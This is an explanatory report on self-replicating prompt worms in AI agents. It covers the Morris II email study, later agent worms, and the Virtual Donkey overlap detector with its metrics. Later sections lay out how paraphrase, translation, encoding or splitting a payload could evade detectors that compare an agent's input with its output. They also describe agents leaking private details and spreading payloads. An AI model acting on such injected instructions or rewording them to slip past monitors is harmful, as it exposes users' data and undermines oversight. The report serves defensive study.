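# Self-replicating prompts that reword themselves, and whether detectors can catch them

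## What is a self-replicating prompt?

A self-replicating prompt is text that makes an AI model act on an instruction and put that instruction into its output, where another model may read it and do the same. The risk arises wherever AI systems read text written by other AI systems, such as email assistants that draft replies, office assistants that build new documents from old ones, and groups of software agents that share files. Security researchers compare such text to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. The best-known demonstration, Morris II, is named after the worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

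In this report, the payload is the travelling instruction together with the action it specifies, and a hop is the payload's passage from an agent's input through its output to the next agent. A defender's easiest option is to look for copying, using a simple program that flags an assistant's outgoing mail if it repeats long stretches of a message the assistant has just read. But the same instruction can be written in many different ways, or in another language. A payload that is reworded at every hop could keep working without leaving any repeated text for such a program to match, and it is not obvious which other kind of detector would do better.

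### Agents, retrieval and hidden instructions

A large language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a program built around such a model. It gives the model an email, a web page or a file, then acts on the output by sending a message, saving a document or calling other software. Some agents wait for a person to approve each step, while others run without anyone watching.

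The model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Years of correspondence do not fit there, so developers add retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The program converts each stored document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a request comes in, the program embeds it too, finds the documents with the closest embeddings (usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them), and adds the top few to the context with the request for the model to use in its answer. If the assistant automatically adds incoming mail to its store, a stranger can put text there just by sending a message.

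This matters mainly because models sometimes treat retrieved mail as instructions to follow rather than material to work with. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks in which someone with no access to a system plants instructions in material that the system will later read. *Indirect*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, adds that the planted text may be invisible to the user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's software that uses a model to score a CV, where the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

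David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that piece in December 2025 to warn security engineers against treating prompt injection like SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text through a separate channel that the database never interprets as a command. A language model has no such channel, because it receives a single sequence of tokens and predicts the next one, regardless of who wrote the earlier ones. Training a model to favour its developer's instructions, or marking the untrusted passages, lowers the odds of a successful injection, but he thinks it's quite possible that nobody will ever rule it out.

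This weakness is especially troublesome in an email assistant because the assistant both reads and sends mail. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an injected prompt could therefore act as a worm, arriving in an email the assistant reads and spreading through the emails it sends. They saw a similar risk when one application's model writes to memory that other applications share.

### The Morris II study

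Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) developed the idea in detail in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. They wrote their own email assistant and attacked it in a laboratory, avoiding commercial products so that they wouldn't release the worm. The figures below come from the paper's January 2025 revision.

Suppose an attacker sends Anna an email containing an instruction for her AI assistant, which stores the email. Some days later, Anna asks the assistant to draft an email or reply to Ben. The assistant retrieves the stored emails most related to the subject. If the attacker's email is among them, the model reads the instruction, which leads it to add private details from the other retrieved emails to the draft and to repeat the instruction there. Anna sends the draft, and Ben's assistant stores it, which completes one hop. The next email that Ben's assistant writes on a related subject may carry the instruction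 to someone else.

The attacker only needs to be able to send one email, and doesn't need to know the model, the embedding method or the contents of anyone's store. The prompt affects the text of an email but not its address, so Anna's private details go to Ben rather than to the attacker. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing or spamming users. They also concede that the leaked details are visible in the draft. Invisible characters could hide the instruction, but a user who reads the draft before sending it would still see the details.

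Cohen and colleagues also described a faster route in the first version of the paper, from March 2024. Some applications use the model's output to choose their next action, such as whether to forward an email, and in these the payload can trigger its own forwarding as soon as it arrives. Both versions call the worm "zero-click". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the recipient need not open an attachment or follow a link, but the application must still index, retrieve and process the hostile text by itself. It also classes the result as proof only that such a worm is feasible, since nobody observed one on public email systems.

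MITRE now lists the method in ATLAS as *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* (AML.T0061). It defines the method as a prompt injection designed to make a model replicate the prompt in its output, so that the prompt can reach other models and persist on the system. According to the entry, attackers typically pair it with other malicious instructions, such as one that leaks data.

### A definition that requires identical text

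The formal definition in Cohen and colleagues splits the prompt into three parts. The first, *j*, is a jailbreak, meaning text that gets a model to follow instructions it would otherwise refuse or ignore. The second, *r*, is the instruction to replicate. The third, *m*, asks for the harmful action. Write *G* for the model and ‖ for joining pieces of text end to end. A self-replicating prompt then satisfies

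$$G(pre_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, suf_1) \rightarrow pre_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p_2 \,\|\, suf_2$$

where *pre* and *suf* stand for any harmless text before and after, and *p* is the product of the action, such as a list of private details. Feed the output back in and the same thing happens again, so that after any number of hops the text still contains *j*, *r* and *m*.

Subscripts mark the parts that change from one side of the arrow to the other, which are the harmless text and the product of the action. The strings *j*, *r* and *m* have no subscripts because they stay the same throughout. The 2024 version was shorter and equally strict. Its simplest form was *G(x)* → *x*, meaning that the model's output is its input. Cohen and colleagues compared prompts to program code, describing an ordinary prompt as code that makes a model produce data and a self-replicating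 prompt as code that makes a model produce more code.

In that comparison, the second piece of code doesn't have to look like the first. An output that makes later agents carry out the same instruction is a functional copy, whatever its wording, but the formula includes such copies only if they are also literal ones. The paper calls its prompts "polymorphic", a term virus researchers use for malware that alters its own appearance, but here it means only that an attacker can choose from many jailbreaks and many harmful actions at the start. The text is supposed to stay the same after launch.

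### How far the copies travelled

For their tests, the authors used emails from Enron, the American energy company whose internal correspondence became a standard research collection. They chose 20 employees at random and gave each a store of 100 emails, 50 sent and 50 received, plus the hostile email.

Retrieval was the bottleneck. A hostile email that opened with an encyclopaedia paragraph about Enron came up in 77.1% of retrievals when the program fetched 70% of the store, and one that opened with congratulations came up in 19.5%. A random draw would have found either email 70% of the time, so the better opening only slightly beat chance. In the fuller test, with 20 emails in the context, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and leaking succeeded for around 20% of replies and expanded drafts. The authors conclude that the worm should reach a new client about once in every five emails.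 A random draw of 20 emails from 101 would include the hostile one at about the same rate, which suggests that copying seldom failed once the email was in the model's context. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the retitled and peer-reviewed version of the study, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each client compromised 20 new ones within the first one to three days.

A separate experiment tested how long the text survives. The authors put the 20 employees in a random order and passed the payload from one to the next. The model wrote an email on a subject taken from the first employee's sent mail, that email became part of the second employee's context, and so on for 20 hops. They did this for 50 orders, or 1,000 hops in all. They measured success only given that retrieval had already worked, so the payload was always in the context. The experiment therefore measures how durable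 the text is but provides little evidence of how fast a worm would spread.

With Gemini 1.5 Flash, copying and leaking together succeeded more than 90% of the time until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40% and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many emails shared the context. In a comparison of models with the context fixed at ten emails, success stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but dropped to 64% at the 20th hop with Gemini 1.5 Pro, equivalent to a compounded loss of a little over 2% per hop. These models were current in 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. The results show that long chains were possible then, but the percentages don't apply to today's assistants.

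Cohen and colleagues counted a replication only if the output contained an exact copy of the string from the input, and they scored partial matches as zero. They called the resulting figures a lower bound because "a modified string can also yield the same desired behavior".

That remark makes the hop results ambiguous. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was scored as failing, it may have dropped the instruction, or it may have altered a few words and passed on a version that still worked. The 36% failure rate at the 20th hop could be mostly one or the other, and the metric cannot separate them. The authors attribute the decline in the later hops to the randomness of the model's output, which is consistent with either explanation. Virtual Donkey, the check that the authors propose, may also miss reworded copies because it too looks for text that an output shares with its input.

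Later work has moved beyond email, and some of it doesn't depend on exact wording. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a prompt that passed between Word documents and, once reworded, got past Microsoft's patch. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies goals that agents spread by persuading one another. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report, relays OpenAI's September 2026 statement that it had found self-replicating injections in its training environments but had no sign of them in any real incident. The AI-driven worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) differs from a self-replicating prompt because it breaks into machines and installs copies of an agent program and, where the hardware allows, of the program's model.

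### Recall, false alarms and AUC

Claims about detectors rely on a few standard measures, which a small example can define. Suppose a detector gives each outgoing email a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four emails that carry a payload get scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, and five harmless ones get 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

Someone has to choose the threshold above which the detector raises an alarm. At 0.65, it flags three of the four true cases and none of the harmless ones. Its recall (or true-positive rate), the share of true cases it flags, is then 75%, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 0%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 raises recall to 100%, but the detector then also flags one in five harmless emails, a false-positive rate of 20%.

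AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures the detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless email. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs, and the attack scores higher in 19 of them (the exception is the attack at 0.3 paired with the harmless email at 0.6), so the AUC is 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. Even with an AUC of 0.95, this detector must either miss a quarter of the attacks or raise false alarms on a fifth of the harmless emails.

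The number of drafts a detector checks also matters. If an office's assistants write 10,000 harmless drafts a day, a detector with a false-positive rate of only 1% would raise 100 false alarms daily, and people who see that many soon stop reading them. Recall can mislead too, because it depends on the true cases the tester happened to collect. If every one of them was an exact copy, a recall of 100% doesn't show how well the detector catches reworded copies.

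## How does a check for verbatim copies work?

Under the Morris II study's definition, the worm's payload must reappear unchanged in the model's output. A draft that carries it must therefore share a long stretch of text with one of the emails the model has just read, which ordinary replies rarely do. Cohen and colleagues used this difference to build an overlap check called the Virtual Donkey, which flags an output that shares strings or word sequences with the input.

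The Virtual Donkey's designers considered having a second language model pick out suspicious emails and drafts. They decided against it because every judgement takes another model run, which costs money and delays the draft, and both problems grow with the volume of mail. They also decided against flagging long emails, since many harmless emails are long and an attacker could shorten the payload. A detector trained on known jailbreaks might miss new ones that don't resemble them. The Virtual Donkey needs no extra model run, because it only compares texts the assistant already has, and it needs no list of known attacks.

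### From draft to warning

The check runs once the model has written a draft. It takes the draft and the emails in the model's context, and goes through four steps:

1. Compare the draft with each email separately, using three measures of shared wording called BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR.
2. Keep the highest value of each measure and discard the rest.
3. Feed the three remaining values to a small classifier, which returns a number between 0 and 1.
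4. If that number reaches a threshold, warn the user, who can read the draft and decide whether to send it.

With ten emails in the context, the first step produces thirty values. Taking the highest makes sense because probably only one of the ten emails contains a payload, and the nine unrelated ones would lower an average. The three highest values can come from different emails, as Xiao notes in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), so they don't necessarily describe a single act of copying.

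Xiao studied DonkeyRail, a later public implementation of the check. The Morris II paper names the three measures but doesn't give the classifier's weights, so the settings and weights below are DonkeyRail's.

### Three measures of shared wording

Researchers developed these measures to grade translation and summarisation programs by comparing their output with versions written by people. The Virtual Donkey uses the email in place of the human version and the draft in place of the program's output. A high score, originally a sign of quality, here suggests that the draft copied the email. In the formulas below, the email has *a* words and the draft has *b*.

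BLEU comes from machine translation and counts runs of consecutive words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it works out what share of the draft's runs also occur in the email. (A run that the draft repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the email.) If those four shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-a/b}\right) \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor lowers the score of a draft that is shorter than the email. Without it, a draft could score highly by repeating just a few words. The second factor multiplies the four shares together, so a draft that has no run of four words in common with the email scores zero. Some programs adjust the formula to avoid these zeros, but DonkeyRail doesn't. A long copy with occasional edits can therefore still score well, but one with frequent edits can't. Replacing every fourth word, for example,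 leaves three quarters of the text intact but no run of four words, so the BLEU score is zero.

ROUGE-L belongs to a family of measures for grading summaries. *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced the family, describes them as counting the units that a machine's summary shares with ideal summaries written by people. The unit in ROUGE-L is the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with any number of other words in between. If that series has *L* words, DonkeyRail's version is

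$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{a+b}$$

Lin (2004) showed why order matters with the sentence "police killed the gunman". The variants "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" contain the same words, but the first keeps three of the original's four words in order and the second keeps only two. DonkeyRail also reduces words to their stems before comparing them, so "kill" would match "killed" and the first variant would match completely. ROUGE-L tolerates insertions and scattered replacements better than BLEU does, but moving passages around lowers the ROUGE-L score because only passages that stay in the same relative order can count together.

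METEOR, another measure from machine translation, pairs up individual words. It accepts identical words, words with the same stem, and synonyms listed in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by meaning. If it finds *k* pairs, and the paired words form *g* unbroken runs, then with the standard settings

$$\text{METEOR} = \frac{k}{0.9a + 0.1b} \times \left(1 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{g}{k}\right)^3\right)$$

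The second factor penalizes scattered matches. It stays close to 1 when the matching words form a few long runs and falls to one half when every matching word stands alone. METEOR therefore tolerates different word endings, some synonyms, and whole passages that have been rearranged.

The first factor explains much of the check's behavior. ROUGE-L divides the number of matching words by the average of the two lengths, while METEOR gives the email's length nine times as much weight as the draft's. Adding a lot of new text around a copy therefore lowers ROUGE-L considerably but METEOR much less.

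The benefit of synonym matching is less clear. In a small set of artificial test texts, Xiao found that matching stems raised one METEOR score from 0.13 to 0.64, while turning off WordNet, which supplies the synonyms, changed none of the scores. WordNet can pair individual words, but a paraphrase often replaces a whole phrase or restructures the sentence.

### A worked example

Suppose an email consists of the harmless sentence "please tell your team the meeting moves to three on friday", which has 11 words. If a draft repeats it exactly, their longest common subsequence is 11 words, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 11 / (11 + 11) = 1.0.

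If the same copy sits inside a 44-word reply, the longest common subsequence is still 11 words, because the match already covers the whole source. ROUGE-L falls to 2 × 11 / (11 + 44) = 0.40 only because the reply is longer.

Now suppose the draft reads "Let colleagues know we now gather friday at 3". It says much the same thing in 9 words but shares only the word "friday" with the source, so ROUGE-L is 2 × 1 / (11 + 9) = 0.10.

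DonkeyRail's classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the three measures with fixed weights and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. With Xiao's published weights rounded to three decimals, and *B*, *R* and *M* standing for the highest BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR values, the score is

$$s = \sigma(-7.573 + 8.426B - 3.163R + 18.382M), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5, the default threshold. If the rest of the 44-word reply shares no words with the source, the results for the three drafts are as follows.

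| Draft | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy, 11 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | above 0.999 |
| Exact copy inside a 44-word reply | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.999 |
| Paraphrase, 9 words | 0 | 0.10 | below 0.10 | about 0.002 or less |

The check flags the long reply despite its modest ROUGE-L because METEOR stays high and has by far the largest weight in the score. When BLEU is 0 and ROUGE-L is 0.2, METEOR has to reach about 0.45 for the score to pass the threshold. Very roughly, the draft has to reproduce half the words of one of the emails.

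ROUGE-L has a negative weight, even though more shared text should be more suspicious. The three measures tend to rise and fall together, and when inputs overlap this much, a regression can give one of them a negative weight to offset the others. The sign therefore doesn't mean that more shared text is less suspicious. As Xiao points out, no single measure determines the result.

The same arithmetic shows that the check can still catch a copy after moderate editing. If a draft copies a whole email but replaces every fourth word with an unrelated one, BLEU is zero, but ROUGE-L is 0.75 and METEOR is about 0.74, which gives a classifier score of about 0.97. Getting below the threshold would take considerably more rewording.

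An exact copy can also go unnoticed if it makes up only a small part of the email it came from, because the check measures how much of that email the draft reproduces. Suppose a 100-word reply repeats a 20-word notice from a 200-word newsletter and shares nothing else with it. METEOR is then about 0.11 and the classifier score about 0.004. A real reply would also share some common words with the newsletter, which would raise the score a little.

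### The original evaluation

Cohen and colleagues used the Enron emails again to train and test the check. They picked 100 employees at random and gave each a store of 100 emails, as before. With ten retrieved emails in its context, the model replied to each of the 50 received emails in every store, producing 5,000 harmless replies. Repeating the procedure with nine retrieved emails and one hostile email produced 5,000 replies labelled as worms. All the hostile emails contained the same payload.

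The two groups were easy to tell apart. The distributions of the highest values for the harmless and hostile groups overlapped by 3% for METEOR, 8% for BLEU and 14% for ROUGE-L. Three simple kinds of classifier, trained on 70% of the replies and tested on the other 30%, had an AUC between 0.99 and 1.00, depending on the classifier and on which measures it used.

In the paper's main result, logistic regression with all three measures had a recall of 1.0 and a false-positive rate of 0.015, or about one false alarm in every 66 harmless drafts. This result depends on a threshold adjusted until recall reached 1.0. At the default threshold of 0.5, recall was also 1.0 but the false-positive rate was 0.028.

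Combining the three measures didn't obviously help. With the threshold again adjusted for full recall, METEOR alone had a false-positive rate of 0.012, compared with 0.015 for all three together and 0.131 for ROUGE-L alone. The gap between 0.012 and 0.015 is only four or five drafts out of roughly 1,500, so it could easily be chance. METEOR seems to have contributed most to the combined detector's performance, as the weights in DonkeyRail would suggest.

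Cohen and colleagues then tested whether the trained classifier could handle material it hadn't been trained on, with 3,000 replies in each test:

- **New actions.** They replaced the instruction to leak private details with one of three others, which added a link to a phishing site, praised a supermarket chain, or made the assistant write like a cowboy. AUC was 0.99 to 1.0.
- **New jailbreak texts.** They drew at random from 20 jailbreaks that they had chosen from a published collection. AUC was 0.96 to 1.0.
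- **A different email collection.** They kept the original payload but replaced the Enron emails with 1,500 from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State. AUC was 0.79 to 0.97.

These ranges cover classifiers with different combinations of measures. For the version with all three, the paper's appendix also gives the error rates.

| Test | Recall at threshold 0.5 | False-positive rate at threshold 0.5 | False-positive rate when recall is 100% |
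|---|---|---|---|
| Original payload, Enron | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Supermarket advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| New jailbreak texts | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Clinton emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

(Xiao later found an error in how the public code calculates rates at a fixed threshold, so it's best to treat the first two columns of figures as approximate.)

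At the default threshold, the check handled new actions and new jailbreaks well. The last column is much worse for most of the tests because a few replies labelled as worms scored lower than most harmless replies. To catch those few, a defender would have to lower the threshold until the check flagged at least half of all harmless mail. The "perfect" recall in the headline result therefore doesn't carry over to most new payloads at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The AUCs are still high because a handful of badly ranked cases hardly changes the average over all pairs.

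The Clinton result is perhaps the most relevant to anyone considering the check. The classifier had trained on the same payload and only the surrounding mail was different, yet the check missed about 6% of the worms and flagged one in eight harmless drafts. ROUGE-L alone did worse, with a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%. The new test also used a single store of 1,500 emails instead of many stores of 100, so the model may have had more closely related emails to draw on and repeated more of their wording. Whatever the reason, weights that suit one organisation's mail may not suit another's.

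### New payloads, but the same kind of copying

These tests use different payloads, but none deliberately rewords its payload between the email the assistant reads and the draft it writes. Every payload still instructs the model to write out the payload's own text, which is what the check looks for.

This also explains why the results for new actions and new jailbreaks are so good. The check compares each draft with the emails behind that draft, so the payload doesn't need to be known in advance. If the model copies a cowboy instruction word for word, the overlap is about as large as when it copies an instruction to leak data. This is an advantage over a detector that has learned the phrases of known jailbreaks. However, the results are little evidence of how well the check works when a payload includes an instruction for each model to reword it.

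The data labelling may have narrowed the tests further. According to the paper, a reply was labelled as a worm if the hostile email was in the context, but Xiao found that the public code instead checks for a fixed phrase from the original role-play text. In several of the data files released with the code, the replies labelled as worms are exactly those that contain this phrase. Under that rule, a reply that passed on a working instruction in different words would be labelled harmless, and a detector that failed to flag it would be scored as correct.

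The harmless replies were also limited, because the model wrote all of them in answer to ordinary incoming emails, and none came from a separate set of requests to quote a message in full or fill in a standard template. In the worked example, an exact copy of the meeting notice gets nearly the highest possible score, although the notice is harmless and the user may well have asked the assistant to pass it on. The false-positive rate of 0.015 is an estimate for mail in which long copies are rare, and the rate could be much higher in an office that often reuses text.

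Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence or can query it and changes the payload in response. They say the Virtual Donkey might be vulnerable to such attacks, and that it makes a worm somewhat harder to build but doesn't prevent one. They still recommend using it because, they say, nothing else at the time stopped an attacker from releasing Morris II.

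## How can a prompt change its text and keep its function?

The Virtual Donkey works only if the payload keeps its wording from one hop to the next. But a reworded payload can still spread if the next agent carries out the instruction and passes it on. Without comparing any text, a tester can check whether the agent does this.

Suppose a tester puts a text *y* into the context of a fresh agent, gives the agent an ordinary task, hands its output to a second agent, and so on down a line. Write

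$$F_n(y) = \Pr(\text{each of the next } n \text{ agents acts on the instruction and passes it on})$$

A text *y* is a functional copy of the original payload *x* if *F*ₙ(*y*), measured for the instruction in *x*, reaches a threshold that the tester chose beforehand. This definition doesn't require *y* to share any wording with *x*, whereas the Morris II formula requires the strings *j*, *r* and *m* to come out unchanged. The drawback is that the result depends on the models, the tasks and the number of hops, so a text can be a functional copy for one assistant and have no effect on another.

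A text can meet either definition without meeting the other. If a draft says "I did not act on the message below" and then includes the message, it contains an exact copy, but that copy may not affect anyone. A reworded payload may still have the full effect.

Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues, in *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, distinguish prompts with the same tokens, prompts with the same embedding, and prompts with similar meaning, which a tester can judge from the cosine similarity of their embeddings or by asking a model or a person. None of these similarities guarantees that two prompts will have the same effect. "Please tell your team the meeting moves to three on Friday" means nearly the same as "Someone wanted us to tell the team that the meeting moves to three on Friday", but only the first is a request to the reader.

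### Rewording once, or at every hop

Talk of prompts that "mutate" often runs together two cases that differ a great deal for an overlap check.

An attacker can rewrite the payload before releasing it, and every agent then copies the new text exactly. An overlap check still works, as it did when Cohen and colleagues swapped in new jailbreak texts.

A prompt can also change its wording between the email an agent reads and the draft it writes. The input and output then differ at every hop, which removes the repetition that a check comparing them relies on.

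Some well-known evasions belong to the first case. Researcher Håkon Måløy's Word worm got past Microsoft's patch once it was reworded, but it still spread by copying. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, describes how Microsoft's Copilot assistant copied the hidden instructions into each new file. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report another example in *ClawWorm* (called AgentWorm in its third version), a study of worms among software agents. One agent program they attacked has a scanner with more than 65 rules for add-on packages. The scanner blocked their original payloads in every attempt but passed all the rewritten ones without flagging anything. This shows a weakness of fixed patterns, but it is little evidence about detectors that compare inputs with outputs.

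Rewording also has to be reliable. If agents copy the payload exactly at one hop in five, a chain of ten hops has only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of containing no exact copy for the check to catch.

### Six kinds of change

The table shows six ways to change one harmless sentence, "Please tell your team the meeting moves to three on Friday". The third column lists the evidence each change leaves for a program that looks for shared wording.

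| Change | Example | What the texts still share | What the next model must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Let colleagues know we now gather Friday at 3" | Names, dates, a few common words | Recognise the request in other words |
| Translation | "Merci de dire à votre équipe que la réunion de vendredi passe à trois heures" | Usually only names, numerals and addresses | Follow instructions in that language |
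| Reordering | "The meeting moves to three on Friday. Please tell your team." | Every word, in shorter runs | Restore the order where it matters |
| Change of format | "Event: meeting. New time: Friday, 3. To do: inform team." | The main content words | Treat the entries as a request and not just a record |
| Encoding | "yadirF no eerht ot sevom gniteem eht maet ruoy llet esaelP" | No words, until a program decodes the text | Decode the text, then follow it |
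| Division | "Please tell your team" in one message, the rest in another | Every word, but spread over two messages | Have both messages in its context and join them |

Some parts of a payload may have to stay the same. If the instruction depends on a particular file name or web address, a paraphrase that changes it breaks the payload. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, treat the survival of such items as a separate goal from the survival of the general intent. These items are useful to defenders because a program can match a short, exact string even when the sentences around it have changed.

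Encoding a prompt removes the overlap between an agent's input and output only if the code changes from hop to hop. If every agent copies the same scrambled string, the input and output match perfectly, and the match is more suspicious than one in plain English because ordinary replies don't contain such strings. Changing the code requires each agent to decode one version and write another without mistakes, which is much harder than copying.

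A payload divided between two messages works only if the assistant retrieves both together, which doesn't depend on the model's ability. If an assistant independently retrieved each half one time in five (about the success rate for a whole email in the fuller Morris II test), it would retrieve both only one time in 25. Two messages on the same subject would probably be retrieved together more often than that, but never more often than the rarer of the two is retrieved.

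### The cost of changing

If each hop preserves the function with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* hops in a row preserve it with probability *pⁿ*. For ten hops, that probability is 0.35 when *p* = 0.9 and 0.90 when *p* = 0.99, so small differences in reliability matter a lot over a long chain.

A payload meant to change at every hop is more fragile than one meant to be copied exactly, because each rewording must preserve the instruction to reword. If a model drops that instruction and keeps the rest, the payload still spreads, but as exact copies that an overlap check can catch.

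However, an outbreak can follow many paths at once. If each affected agent passes its output to *k* new agents, and the payload succeeds at each hop with probability *p*, the expected number of newly affected agents after *n* hops is (*kp*)ⁿ. With *k* = 2 and *p* = 0.9, that is about 357 after ten hops, even though the payload has only a 35% chance of getting through any particular ten-hop path. This number grows whenever *kp* is above 1, so with two contacts per agent, a payload could fail at nearly half of its hops and still spread.

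Branching also makes selection possible. Different agents will word the payload differently, and the wordings that work best will leave the most copies. For example, two versions might start out equally common, with each copy reaching two agents. If one version survives a hop with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6, the first will make up 88% of the copies after five hops. The average survival rate will have risen from 0.75 to about 0.87 because the weaker version leaves fewer copies, not because any single copy has improved.

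Selection works only if copies inherit what made their source durable, and heavy rewording makes that less likely. Suppose rewording turns four in ten surviving copies of the durable version into the fragile one. The durable line then grows by a factor of 2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.08 per hop while the fragile line grows by 1.2, so the durable version's share shrinks towards zero. Selection can therefore offset some of the loss if the changes are modest, but heavier rewriting leaves fewer inherited differences for it to act on. An overlap check would also favour copies that reword more, since it stops those closest to their source.

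I would treat all of this as a calculation of what could happen. The hop experiments described next followed separate chains without competing versions, so they don't measure selection.

### What happened when agents rewrote a worm

Zhang and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents on a private test network. OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people run on their own machines and connect to chat services. It loads a set of instruction files whenever a session starts, and the payload was designed to get itself written into one of them. Across 1,800 trials with four models, the payload installed itself, acted and passed itself on 64.5% of the time.

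An agent could pass on the payload by sharing a link to a web page that contained it, recommending an add-on package that contained it, or writing it out in a chat message. Only the chat route required a language model to regenerate the text at each hop. The researchers followed 30 chains per route for up to five hops.

| Route | Average chain length (maximum 5) | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | 4.1 | 0.86 |
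| Add-on package | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Text written by the agent | 3.0 | 0.74 |

Zhang and colleagues saw the regenerated text lose authority as it passed from agent to agent. For instance, a coordinator's directive became a peer's suggestion. The instructions about the configuration file also became vaguer. The text kept its topic but became less forceful, which is the difference between meaning and function that the two sentences about the meeting illustrate.

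Distrust of chat messages alone probably doesn't explain why the text route did badly. In the single-hop trials with Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model, the text route succeeded 96% of the time, more than either of the others. The chain lengths also suggest that the losses came late. A constant success rate of 0.74 per hop would give an average of about 2.2 hops out of five, but the reported average is 3.0. Unless the two figures were calculated on different bases, early hops must have succeeded at a rate above 0.74 and later ones at a rate below it. If the decline continues, extrapolating from the first few hops would overstate how far a reworded payload gets.

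The researchers designed the text route to keep the payload's wording intact, but the models altered it anyway. The 0.74 therefore measures unwanted drift, and a payload built to tolerate rewording might do better.

The scoring is closer to a functional test than the scoring in Morris II, but part of it still depends on wording. The researchers checked whether the payload had acted, whatever its wording, by looking for files it should have created on the machine. However, they searched the instruction file for particular keywords to determine whether the payload had installed itself. A working paraphrase that avoided those keywords would count as a failure, so the true survival rate could be somewhat higher.

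Some agents running Kimi-K2.5, the most resistant of the four models, blocked the payload's harmful command but still sent the payload to other agents. With this model, the command ran in 48% of trials and the payload spread in 55%. A tester who counts only harmful actions would miss the agents that only spread the payload.

With the other two routes, an attacker can use an easier method than rewording. The agent's message needs to contain only a link or a package name, which the receiving agent uses to fetch the full text, identical every time. The message therefore works as a copy of the payload while containing almost none of its wording. The chains that used this method were the longest.

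Zhang and colleagues estimated how the worm might spread among 40,000 agents by multiplying the success rate by five contacts per cycle, which is a guess. That gives 4.2 new cases per affected agent for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5, both well above the threshold of 1. The first version of the paper also assumed that nobody cleans affected agents, so the worm eventually reaches every agent at any success rate above zero. In the third version, the share of affected agents settles at 95–97% if operators clean 5% of them per cycle, and at 37–58% if they clean 50%. The model uses one success rate for every hop, which doesn't fit the decline they measured for regenerated text.

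### Intent can outlast wording

Zha and Wang studied more directly what survives when agents summarise, paraphrase or compress their messages. They compared payloads tuned in advance to withstand these changes with untuned ones. The tuned payloads preserved more of the intent to persist and spread, but the survival of exact wording still depended on how heavily the text was compressed or paraphrased.

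This result is the clearest sign in these studies that a prompt can change its wording and keep its function, but it shows only that tuning raised retention, not by how much. Zha and Wang withheld the retention figures, the payloads and the names of the three agent programs they attacked while the programs' maintainers worked on fixes, so the increase could have been from 10% to 20% or from 50% to 95%. Retention here also means that a model judged the transformed text to have kept its aims, which is weaker evidence than watching an agent act on it.

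A separate test followed agents' behaviour. In each of the three programs, and in one chain that crossed between programs, the worm completed three hops with no human involvement after the first message. A chain this short can succeed despite substantial loss at every hop, since at 0.74 per hop it would complete all three about 40% of the time. Zha and Wang also report 100% compliance over several hops for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two small models that their developers have since replaced.

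### Harmless text that replicates by itself

Researchers in artificial life, the study of how lifelike behaviour such as self-copying can arise in simple systems, have found self-replicating prompts that nobody designed. Stenzel and colleagues gave a language model some text, then repeatedly fed each answer back in as the next prompt. They counted a prompt as self-replicating once it had recurred exactly, at regular intervals, at least four times.

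Two very small models soon got stuck repeating polite offers of help. Qwen 1.5, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), took a median of 13 steps to get stuck, and TinyDolphin, with 1.1 billion, took 21. Mistral, with 7 billion, lasted 191 steps on average. Its answers kept making the same point in slightly different words, with "essential" in one and "vital" in the next. Stenzel and colleagues think its training probably pushes it to rephrase whatever it receives.

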